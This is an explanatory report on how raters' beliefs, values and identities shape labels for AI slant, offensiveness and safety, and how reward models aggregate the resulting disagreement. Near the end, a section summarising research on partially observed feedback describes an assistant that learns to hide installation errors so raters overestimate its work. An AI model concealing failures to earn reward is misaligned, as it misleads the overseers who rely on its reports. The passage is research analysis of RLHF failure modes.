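There is much less evidence about AI answers, and the largest study had people judge their slant instead of their truth. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) explains that the answers were anonymous, so people couldn't judge a model by its maker's reputation.

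Surprisingly, Republicans and Democrats both thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people perceived less slant, and Republicans' opinions changed the most. The models are out of date, but the experiment is still the best example of partisans judging identical chatbot answers.

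These ratings of perceived slant don't show whether an answer is factually correct. Most of the topics involve trade-offs between values, where an answer can lean one way without saying anything false. Even on a factual question, two raters may both call an answer left-leaning when one thinks it is accurate and the other thinks it is wrong. A model trained to avoid answers that people perceive as slanted might learn to be more balanced about abortion, but it might also learn to be vague about the climate.

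What people have heard about a chatbot also affects whether they think it is politically biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans who received no message about bias were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Messages describing such a bias made both groups more likely to say so, and the difference between them was no longer statistically detectable. A rater's opinion of a chatbot could therefore affect how they judge its claims, as liking a politician affected the judgments of Draws and colleagues' workers, but nobody seems to have tested this with raters.

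A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which raters of known politics labelled the accuracy of identical AI answers. The closest study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), gave people AI fact-checkers that leaned towards or away from their politics. Most participants recognised their chatbot's leaning. But they used the chatbots to check headlines, and each chatbot's accuracy depended partly on which websites it could consult, so the experiment doesn't show how partisans would grade the same answer.

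The news studies are therefore the best available guide to how raters would label political claims in AI answers, though differences between the two tasks could make raters more or less accurate. Allen and colleagues found that naming an article's publisher brought raters slightly closer to the fact-checkers, and chatbot answers often lack any such clue. They also have no politician's name attached, which removes one known source of error. But a long answer can include one doubtful political claim among a dozen uncontroversial ones, and a rater who gives the whole answer a single score may never decide whether that claim is true.

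## Ratings of offence and harm, and how much identity explains

Developers also ask raters whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's answer is harmful. These are value judgments, but they usually depend on facts the rater has to settle first, such as what the writer meant. One comment in *D3CODE*, the cross-cultural collection of offensiveness ratings, calls a man a child predator and mocks Donald Trump's supporters for defending him. Raters may see the comment as blunt criticism or a vicious lie, depending on whether they think the accusation is true. Most raters in Latin America and Oceania called the comment offensive, while most in North America and Western Europe did not. However, each regional majority comes from only about four people, and raters weren't asked whether they believed the accusation.

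Judging harm often requires a prediction as well. Two raters may agree that a chatbot shouldn't give dangerous medical advice but disagree about whether its advice on fasting would hurt anyone.

### Racism, dialect and swearing

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that much later research builds on. In the first, 641 American workers on Mechanical Turk rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five were vulgar. No post belonged to more than one category.

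The workers then answered questions about seven attitudes: racist beliefs (denying racial inequality or resenting minorities), support for people's freedom to say offensive things, belief that hate speech does harm, traditionalism, language purism (the view that there is one correct way to use English), empathy and altruism. The table shows how some of these attitudes, and the workers' politics, correlated with their ratings. A dash means the researchers found no reliable association.

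| Rater's attitude or politics | Anti-Black posts rated racist | AAE posts rated racist | Vulgar posts rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | +0.09 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | +0.08 (borderline) | +0.17 |
| Support for offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | +0.53 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | +0.25 |
| Language purism | −0.17 | – | +0.11 |

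Raters with higher scores for racist beliefs were less likely to see racism in the anti-Black posts and slightly more likely to see it in the AAE posts. Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in raters' average scores for the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. No attitude reliably predicted how offensive raters found the AAE posts.

Some of the disagreement about the anti-Black posts may be factual. One post reads "I don't get government benefits just for being white", which implies that other people get benefits just for being Black. Raters who believe this may read the post as a complaint about policy, while raters who know it is false may read it as a racist myth. Sap and colleagues asked only how offensive and racist the posts were, so their data can't separate these beliefs from raters' standards for what counts as racist. Some of the correlation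 is also nearly circular. Another post plays down anti-Black racism, and the scale for racist beliefs measures, among other things, whether people deny racial inequality, so raters who score high on the scale are likely to agree with the post, and people rarely call a statement racist if they agree with it.

The second experiment was closer to ordinary data labelling, with 571 posts, 173 raters and six ratings per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist. Conservatives rated AAE posts as both more racist and more offensive than liberals did, but these posts could also contain swearing and slurs. Conservatives may have been reacting to those words more than to the dialect, since they had also objected to swearing more than liberals did in the first experiment, where none of the vulgar posts was in AAE.

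The difference was especially large for posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed as a friendly form of address. To judge such a post, a rater has to work out who is speaking and whether they mean an insult. Black and White raters didn't detectably differ in how offensive they found the AAE posts in the first experiment, so a rater's race poorly predicts whether they will read the dialect as its speakers do. Local knowledge, like that of Patton and colleagues' community raters, may predict this better.

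Sap and colleagues also compared raters with Perspective API, a commercial system that scores the toxicity of text. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The researchers interpret this as a sign that the system underestimates the toxicity of such posts. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and a correlation shows only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether either set is too low.

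### Reporting a feature and enforcing a rule

One way to separate fact from value is to ask raters about the facts and then apply a fixed rule to their answers. If a building bans large dogs, raters could say whether each dog is large, and a computer could identify which dogs break the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same verdicts as asking people directly whether the rule was broken.

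The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some participants saw an image or a comment and reported whether each feature was present, without knowing about the code. If they reported any of the three, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Other participants read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their decision. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged every item under each condition.

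People who only reported features gave answers that implied a violation more often, although the two methods should agree. For a typical item, the share of people whose answers implied a violation differed between the methods by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically reliable for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. It was reliable for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

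Balagopalan and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the gap. Telling people the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove it. In a smaller check, it made no detectable difference whether people judged before or after naming the features, or whether they were asked about complying with the code or violating it.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. For example, a rater who is 60% sure that a dog counts as large may say yes if the question is only whether the dog is large. If the question is whether its owner has broken the rules, the same rater may want to be 70% sure, and so answer no, even though they are just as certain about the dog's size as before.

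The method of combining answers may also account for some of the gap. A rater with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting each of three absent features has a 14% chance of reporting at least one, and one is enough to count as a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues did find that people who didn't know the rule reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. But people who had read the rule named features as reasons for their verdict, so those who found no violation had little reason to name any.

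The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on people's direct verdicts about new items. Models trained on the feature reports were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The loss in accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. On the comments, using direct verdicts instead of feature reports improved accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.1 points from moving to a larger model.

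These tests treat the direct verdicts as correct. That makes sense for a developer who wants to predict how people would apply a rule, but one who wants to know how much sugar is in a meal has no reason to prefer labels from people worried about punishing somebody.

The experiment also makes cultural groups harder to compare. Like Patton and colleagues' community raters, a group may report a threat more often partly because its members have more to lose if they miss it. Asking about features helps to separate fact from value, but what people expect to follow from an answer can still affect how they report the facts.

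### One safety label from sixteen questions

Most safety datasets have too few ratings per item to compare groups of raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset built mainly to provide enough. In the set it describes most fully, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers recruited raters across three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, and removed 19 for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast. People in India and the United States rated a second set of 990 conversations.

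Raters of the first set answered 16 safety questions about each conversation. The question about misinformation, meaning theories that are "demonstrably false or outdated", was factual. Raters also judged whether the conversation could directly lead to serious harm, which requires a prediction, and whether it incited hatred against a group. Other questions concerned company policy, such as whether the chatbot had promoted a brand.

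To get one label per rater, Aroyo and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of these questions. This mixes very different objections. If 17 of 100 raters find only misinformation in a conversation, another 17 only hatred, and another 17 only a brand promotion, a majority of 51 will have labelled it unsafe, although each objection came from only 17 raters.

In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. On 30% of all the conversations, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe. The experts may have caught false claims that the crowd missed, or may have had stricter standards. The overall labels don't show which, but the dataset includes the answers to each question, so a researcher could check whether the gap is wider for misinformation than for the policy questions.

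### Moral values in 21 countries

The ratings in *D3CODE* come from 4,309 people in 21 countries, who judged English-language social media comments on a five-point scale. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis from the same project, compared eight world regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, average offensiveness ratings ranged from 0.80, in both Oceania and the region covering China and culturally related countries, to 1.19 in Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed reliably. Half the raters had read a definition of extremely offensive language, which reduced the regional differences only slightly.

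Some of these differences may reflect how well people understood the comments. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in China and its neighbours. People in mostly English-speaking countries probably didn't understand less, so raters elsewhere may have guessed more often instead of admitting confusion. If so, some of their ratings are based on a misreading of the comment.

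Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their moral values, including Care, which covers concern about other people's physical and emotional suffering. Davani and colleagues split each person's Care score into the average for their country and the person's distance from that average. People who scored one point above their country's average gave ratings 0.14 points higher, a small but reliable effect. The country's average did not reliably predict ratings.

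These results leave open whether countries matter as well as individual values. The estimated effect of a country's average Care score was larger than the individual effect, at 0.27 points, but was not statistically significant, partly because there were only 21 countries to compare. The individual effect is modest. Even if individual Care scores had a standard deviation of one point, which would be large on a five-point scale, they would explain only about 1% of the variation in ratings.

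*D3CODE* adds a second reason for caution, because raters who shared a region or a moral outlook still agreed very little. The study sorted raters into six groups with similar moral profiles and compared these with the eight regions. The regions were generally more distinct than the moral groups, although the most distinctive ratings of all came from a moral group whose members gave little weight to purity. Agreement within groups of either kind was between 0.07 and 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

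### How much of the variation identity explains

Two groups' average ratings can differ reliably even when group membership explains very little of the variation in ratings. Statisticians measure that variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and can estimate how much of it comes from each source. In Davani and colleagues' data, differences between individual raters account for 39.5% of the variance, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. The other 57% comes from the comments themselves and from unexplained variation.

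The individual share measures how far each rater's scores are consistently higher or lower than other people's. It reflects the rater's moral values, but also their strictness and how they use rating scales, since some people rarely choose the ends. A large individual share therefore doesn't show that each person sees different facts.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, asked how much of the individual share identity can explain. They searched more than a thousand records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where they came from. For datasets with graded ratings, they began with the model

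$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s score for item $j$, $\beta_0$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is the rater's tendency to score high or low, $v_j$ is how unsafe people generally find the item, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the remainder. The researchers then added the rater's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and measured how much this reduced the variance of $u_i$. If the variance fell to zero, these demographics would fully explain why some raters are stricter than others.

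The variance fell by about 5% on average. The researchers repeated the test with cultural zones, which group countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The zones also reduced the variance by about 5%, and by almost as much when the model already included demographics. The improvement over demographics alone was statistically reliable in six of the eight datasets, so a rater pool that is diverse only by age, gender and ethnicity misses some of the cultural differences in ratings.

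The average depends heavily on *CulturalFrames*, where cultural zones reduced the variance by 18%. Without it, the average reduction is about 3%. Raters from each culture in that study judged a separate set of images, so some of the apparent difference between raters may come from the images. These figures are percentages of the variation between raters, not of all variation. If raters account for about 40% of all variation, as in Davani and colleagues' data, then 5% of the variation between raters is only 2% of the total.

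Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) found a somewhat higher figure in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, which analysed labels of whether English and Spanish tweets were sexist. Raters' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together explained about 8% of the variance in the labels, and the content of the tweet mattered far more.

All these figures are much smaller than the third of the variation that racist beliefs explained in Sap and colleagues' first experiment. That experiment measured an attitude closely related to the posts' subject, and averaging each person's ratings over five posts removed much of the noise. A broad category such as age is less closely related to most content. A developer who expects trouble with a particular topic would probably learn more from asking raters a few questions about it than from a long demographic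 form.

### Small gaps near a threshold

An influence this small can still determine a label. Suppose raters from groups A and B rate how harmful some answers are on a scale from 0 to 100, and call an answer harmful if they score it above 50. Group A's average is always four points higher than group B's, and scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16.

| Answer | Average score, A and B | Raters who say harmful, A and B | Majority label, A and B |
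|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 28 and 24 | 8% and 5% | Not harmful, not harmful |
| Borderline | 52 and 48 | 55% and 45% | Harmful, not harmful |
| Severe | 76 and 72 | 95% and 92% | Harmful, harmful |

If the two groups are the same size, identity explains only about 1.5% of the variance in scores for each of these answers. Although a rater's group correctly predicts their label for the borderline answer only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, the two groups' majorities give that answer opposite labels.

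Larger panels make the difference between the groups more visible because they average out individual variation. A panel of five people from group A will label the borderline answer harmful 59% of the time, and a panel of 101 will 84% of the time. For group B, the figures are 41% and 16%.

The example doesn't depend on why the averages differ. Group A might expect slightly more people to follow a piece of bad advice, or it might expect the same number but mind it slightly more.

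Saakyan and colleagues tried to count such cases in real data. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether people's values were more traditional or secular and whether they emphasised survival or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if most raters from exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe while raters from the others judged it safe. In four of the datasets, 11% to 14% of items met this definition. With a stricter threshold, the overall rate fell to about 3%. One item was a comment expressing disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from a traditional quadrant labelled it offensive, and none of the eight from a secular one did.

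Some of these items probably qualified by chance. Suppose that half the people in each of two quadrants consider an item unsafe, and that five people from each quadrant rate it. Under the looser definition, the item would count as culturally sensitive about 30% of the time, even though the two cultures don't differ. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the 13% rate among the DICES conversations from India and the United States, which had about 52 ratings each. The true share of items that depend on culture is therefore uncertain, but it could easily be larger than a developer would expect from a variance of 2%.

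### Predicting a person from their group

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. If White raters are on average more likely than others to label AAE as toxic, it doesn't follow that a particular White rater is. The fallacy matters to developers who want to fill gaps in a rater pool by predicting what a missing person would have said.

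Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help predict individual raters' labels, using about 112,000 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their basic model combined a shared language model with a separate final layer for each rater, trained on that rater's labels. A second version added a layer shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third kept the added layers but assigned raters to groups at random.

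Real groups were no better than random ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the models' scores for women were 62.2 without any groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. No difference for any group was statistically significant.

Identity may still have affected the labels. The model already had about 20 labels from a typical rater, and these may have contained any information that the rater's gender or age would have added. A fairer test is to predict the labels of raters for whom the model has no earlier labels.

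Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran this test with a larger language model and five datasets, covering 2,614 American raters. The data included DICES and the offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, which had differed on average between Black and White raters. When the test raters also appeared in the training data, giving the model their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions. Giving it an identification number for each rater improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number gave no further benefit. For new raters, adding demographics to the text barely improved the predictions.

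The researchers then worked out why demographics had seemed to help. Nearly all the improvement came from raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description is enough to identify her. There was no consistent gain for raters with common profiles. The model had learned to recognise particular people but had learned little about how their backgrounds affected their ratings.

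Orlikowski and colleagues, however, describe work by Eve Fleisig and two co-authors in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than identification numbers did. The 2025 experiment left out politics, religion and moral values, which in other studies were sometimes more closely related to the ratings than age or gender. The threshold example shows why poor predictions of individuals don't rule out a difference between groups. Guessing a rater's label from their group would fail almost half the time on the borderline answer, but a developer who hired only from group A would still usually get a different majority label from one who hired only from group B.

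Gender is often a particularly weak predictor. POPQUORN found no detectable difference between women's and men's ratings of offensiveness. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Laura Biester and colleagues that found no significant gender differences in four labelling tasks. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field by Xu and Jurgens (2026), reports that demographics don't consistently explain disagreement in tasks such as judging word similarity or whether one sentence follows from another. The second task is largely factual. Identity seems to matter more when the content concerns the rater's own group. LGBTQ raters, for instance, tend to find homophobic comments more toxic than other people do.

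### Raters who disagree with themselves

Demographics can't predict how a rater's answer to the same question will change from one day to the next. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency within individual raters' scores in two collections of human feedback. In PRISM, people from many countries scored replies from chatbots, and some scored the same exchange more than once. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, also on a scale of up to 100. For three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

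In the most extreme case, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to interfere with a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording and believe the rater was making up a preference on the spot. The rater may also have misunderstood the second request, which presented the goal as maximising power output. Someone who doesn't know the effect of suppressing a reactor's automatic shutdown might think that sounds useful. In that case, the scores differ because of a factual mistake about what the instructions would do.

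Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the raters' inconsistency in PluriHarms. With 100 raters, the researchers can't rule out small effects, but a developer evidently couldn't avoid inconsistent raters by hiring from a particular group. Inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency either, because it persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

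The more inconsistent half of the raters also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unreliable answers bias the results towards leniency. But the scale may produce some of this pattern, because a rater who scores nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can't vary as much as one who scores mostly near the middle. Removing the inconsistent raters could therefore exclude some careful but more lenient people whose disagreement with the stricter raters may be genuine.

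## What a reward model learns when raters see different facts

Training a reward model means fitting one formula, usually the Bradley–Terry model, to every comparison. The reward model has no separate place to record that a rater was inconsistent, held unusual values or believed something false. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) introduces the Bradley–Terry model with an example from the PRISM human feedback dataset. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One chatbot answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent news. The person preferred the second answer, probably because they believed that Ramaphosa was president, though they may just have liked the longer and more careful reply. The reward model receives the question, the two answers and the choice without the person's reason.

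### How comparisons become scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ and assumes that raters choose the higher-scoring answer more often as the gap between the scores grows:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88% of the time.

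Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If $w_i$ is the answer that a rater preferred in comparison $i$ and $l_i$ is the one they rejected, training minimises the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(w_i) - r(l_i)\big).$$

The lower the model scores the rater's preferred answer relative to the other answer, the more the comparison adds to this sum. It adds 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so training changes the scores mainly to fit choices that the model predicted incorrectly.

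The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would change none of its predictions. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is true, and raters who compare two false answers will still rank one above the other.

### A 70–30 split about the facts

The following numbers are an illustration, not data. Two answers to a question contradict each other. Of the raters, 70% see answer 1 as accurate and 30% see answer 2 as accurate. Everybody wants accuracy, and each rater prefers the answer they see as accurate with probability 0.88, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. The share of all comparisons that answer 1 wins is

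$$0.7 \times 0.88 + 0.3 \times 0.12 \approx 0.65.$$

The reward model has to reproduce this pooled figure with a single gap, and the gap that does so is $\log(0.652/0.348) \approx 0.63$.

The reward model's fitted gap between the two answers is 0.63, which matches no rater. Most raters favour answer 1 by 2, and the rest favour answer 2 by the same amount. The average of their gaps is also different, at 0.8. The fitted gap would be right for a population in which everyone leaned slightly towards answer 1.

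Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that one can't expect more than this from the data, because comparisons contain only the pooled probability that one answer beats another. Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to those probabilities. The fit is perfect for one pair of answers but may not be for many. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that one Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of raters who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model.

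A policy that always picks the top-scoring answer will give answer 1 every time, as it would if all the raters had agreed. The smaller gap matters only if something else counteracts the reward, such as the penalty for drifting from the original model. Under the formula that underlies DPO, a model that started with even odds would give answer 1 about 65% of the time if the penalty's strength $\beta$ were 1. If $\beta$ were 0.1, it would give answer 1 99.8% of the time and almost never give the answer that a third of the raters' choices favoured.

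That is a good result if the 70% are right, because training has removed the minority's mistake, but if they have misread the source, training has made the model state their mistake with near certainty. The comparisons, scores and loss are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one has occurred.

### Other explanations for the same 65%

A clash of values can produce the same labels as a disagreement about the facts, as with the four imaginary raters of the protest video. For example, both answers could be accurate, but answer 1 blunt and answer 2 tactful. If 70% of raters prefer bluntness, 30% prefer tact, and each picks the answer they prefer with probability 0.88, answer 1 again wins 65% of comparisons and the fitted gap is again 0.63. Collecting more comparisons would make the 65% estimate more precise but would not show which kind of disagreement produced it.

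Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study how much anonymous forced choices can reveal about the disagreement behind them. They prove that such choices can't distinguish lasting differences between raters from random inconsistency, or from raters who have no preference and pick an answer because the form requires one. Their paper considers two remedies, which are to ask the same rater twice and to let raters abstain. Applying their formulas to the example gives the following:

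| What lies behind the choices | Answer 1 wins | Two raters disagree | A rater disagrees with themselves | Raters who would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 split in beliefs | 65% | 45% | 21% | 0% |
| 70–30 split in values | 65% | 45% | 21% | 0% |
| Everyone leans slightly to answer 1 | 65% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| 30% always choose answer 1, 70% guess | 65% | 45% | 35% | 70% |

Asking raters the same question more than once identifies the population in which everyone has the same slight leaning, because its members contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another. Letting raters abstain identifies those who are guessing. But the table's rows for beliefs and values match in every column. A rater who holds a false belief can be just as consistent, and just as unwilling to abstain, as one who holds an unusual value, so telling them apart requires a different kind of question.

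The remedies also require many labels. Saravanan and colleagues tested them only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels for each question, whereas most of InstructGPT's comparisons had one. Their proofs assume that a rater's two answers are independent, but real raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make disagreements between raters look more persistent than they are.

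The difference matters because, as with the protest video, evidence can settle only the factual split. If the 30% accept a reliable source, raters choose answer 1 in 88% of comparisons and the fitted gap returns to 2. No source will change a preference for tact, so the developer has to decide how to weigh the two groups, for example by following the majority, giving tactful answers to those who want them, or looking for an answer both groups can accept.

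A developer who mistakes a factual dispute for a clash of values may build a model that tells each group what it already believes. A developer who makes the opposite mistake may discard the minority's labels as errors.

Some questions of fact have two correct answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which people can date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A reward model that favors one date would teach a chatbot to give that date and omit the other. Specifying the event in the question would settle which date to give, but more evidence about either event wouldn't.

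To find out how often this loss occurs, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three chatbot responses as acceptable or not. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of prompts at least two responses won majority approval. This is weaker evidence of coexisting viewpoints than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting that share at random would have produced two or more majority-approved responses for about 80% of prompts. The study does show that people often accept several answers when a form allows it, which a forced choice between two answers conceals.

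### Rewards for what raters believe

In the 70–30 example, each rater rewards the answer that they think is accurate. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, develop a general model of this. A rater sees an observation $o$, such as a log of what an AI assistant did, but not the full course of events $s$. The rater has a belief $B(s \mid o)$, which is the probability they assign to each possible course of events after seeing the log. If $G(s)$ is how good those events would really be, the rater judges the log by its expected value:

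$$\bar G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s).$$

The rater then chooses between two logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\bar G$ in place of the true reward. Standard training treats $\bar G$ as the true reward because it assumes that raters see everything. With unlimited comparisons, it learns $\bar G$ up to a constant and favours the policy whose results look best to the rater.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant has to install two pieces of software. It can skip the second, attempt it normally, or attempt it while suppressing any error messages. When the log contains nothing about the second installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. The researchers call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant earns reward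 by making raters overestimate its work.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant turns on detailed reporting, which the rater finds tedious. A rater who assumes that a missing entry means the assistant did nothing will still reward the detailed reports. The paper calls this overjustification: the assistant sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated. Lang and colleagues prove that when training on such feedback favors a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the favored policy must have at least one of these two faults. The same holds for DPO.

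Their analysis assumes a single rater, although they note that beliefs can differ between people. This report extends their analysis to two groups below.

Take two raters who share the same values but have different beliefs, such as the pair from the earlier illustration who watched a blurry shot of protesters near a door. One ended up 80% sure of a blockade and the other 33% sure. Now they compare answer 1, that the protesters blocked the door, with answer 2, that they didn't. Both raters consider an accurate answer 2.5 points better than an inaccurate one. A rater who gives answer 1 a probability $q$ of being accurate therefore sees an expected gap of

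$$2.5q - 2.5(1-q) = 2.5(2q-1).$$

The table shows what happens with the blurry shot and with the much clearer one from the same illustration.

| Footage | Belief in a blockade | Expected gap | Chance of preferring answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry, first rater | 80% | 1.50 | 82% |
| Blurry, second rater | 33% | −0.83 | 30% |
| Clear, first rater | 99.5% | 2.48 | 92% |
| Clear, second rater | 96% | 2.31 | 91% |

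If half of all raters resemble the first rater and half resemble the second, answer 1 wins 56% of comparisons after the blurry shot, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.24. After the clear shot, answer 1 wins 92% and the gap is about 2.4, although the raters' values are the same. The small gap learned from the blurry footage would suggest that people hardly care which answer they get, when both raters care a great deal but disagree about what they saw.

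Asking raters for their beliefs as well as their preferences would show whether they disagree about the facts or value accuracy differently. Dividing each rater's expected gap by $2q-1$, where $q$ is the probability they give to a blockade, yields 2.5 for both, so they value accuracy equally. If both had said they were 80% sure of a blockade but made the choices they did, the results would have been 2.5 for one and about −1.4 for the other. The second rater would then prefer an answer they thought was probably false, and footage of the door would not change that preference.

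This calculation fails for a rater who is exactly 50% sure, because the expected gap is then zero however much they care about accuracy. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that even a developer who knows a rater's beliefs perfectly may be unable to work out the rater's values, because different sets of values can lead to identical choices. The calculation also depends on honest answers, since a rater who exaggerates their certainty out of loyalty to one side would appear to care less about accuracy than they do.

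Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show that choices alone can sometimes separate people's goals from their beliefs. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly, and people compare short stretches of its route. Among people who all want the robot to reach the treasure, someone who thinks the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge will prefer a route that heads left, while someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end won't. They model each choice as depending on the reward earned so far plus the person's estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. Rewards depend on each step and the estimate depends only on where the stretch ends, so comparing many different stretches can separate the two. Two finished answers to a question about a protest can't be split into rewards so far and an estimate of what follows, so a developer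 would probably have to ask raters about the facts directly.

Some experimental evidence supports these models' assumption that beliefs affect preference labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Which is better depends on how well the car drives. In the paper's human study, changing what people believed about an AI agent's abilities changed their preferences. Those beliefs concerned an agent's competence, though, and no comparable experiment has varied beliefs that divide people by worldview.

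### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. A rater's beliefs are one example, and the rater's identity, instructions and mood are others. The paper analyzes how training combines labels when this context is missing from the reward model's input.

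The answer is that it holds a kind of election. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of all raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and $A$ is the set of possible answers, the Borda count of $a$ is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b),$$

or the average share of comparisons that $a$ wins. The Borda count is an old voting rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in exactly the order it gives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up for comparison.

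This order can differ from the one a developer wants. The paper's main example is a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 to the 80% of users who find it a slight nuisance and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is then +1.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

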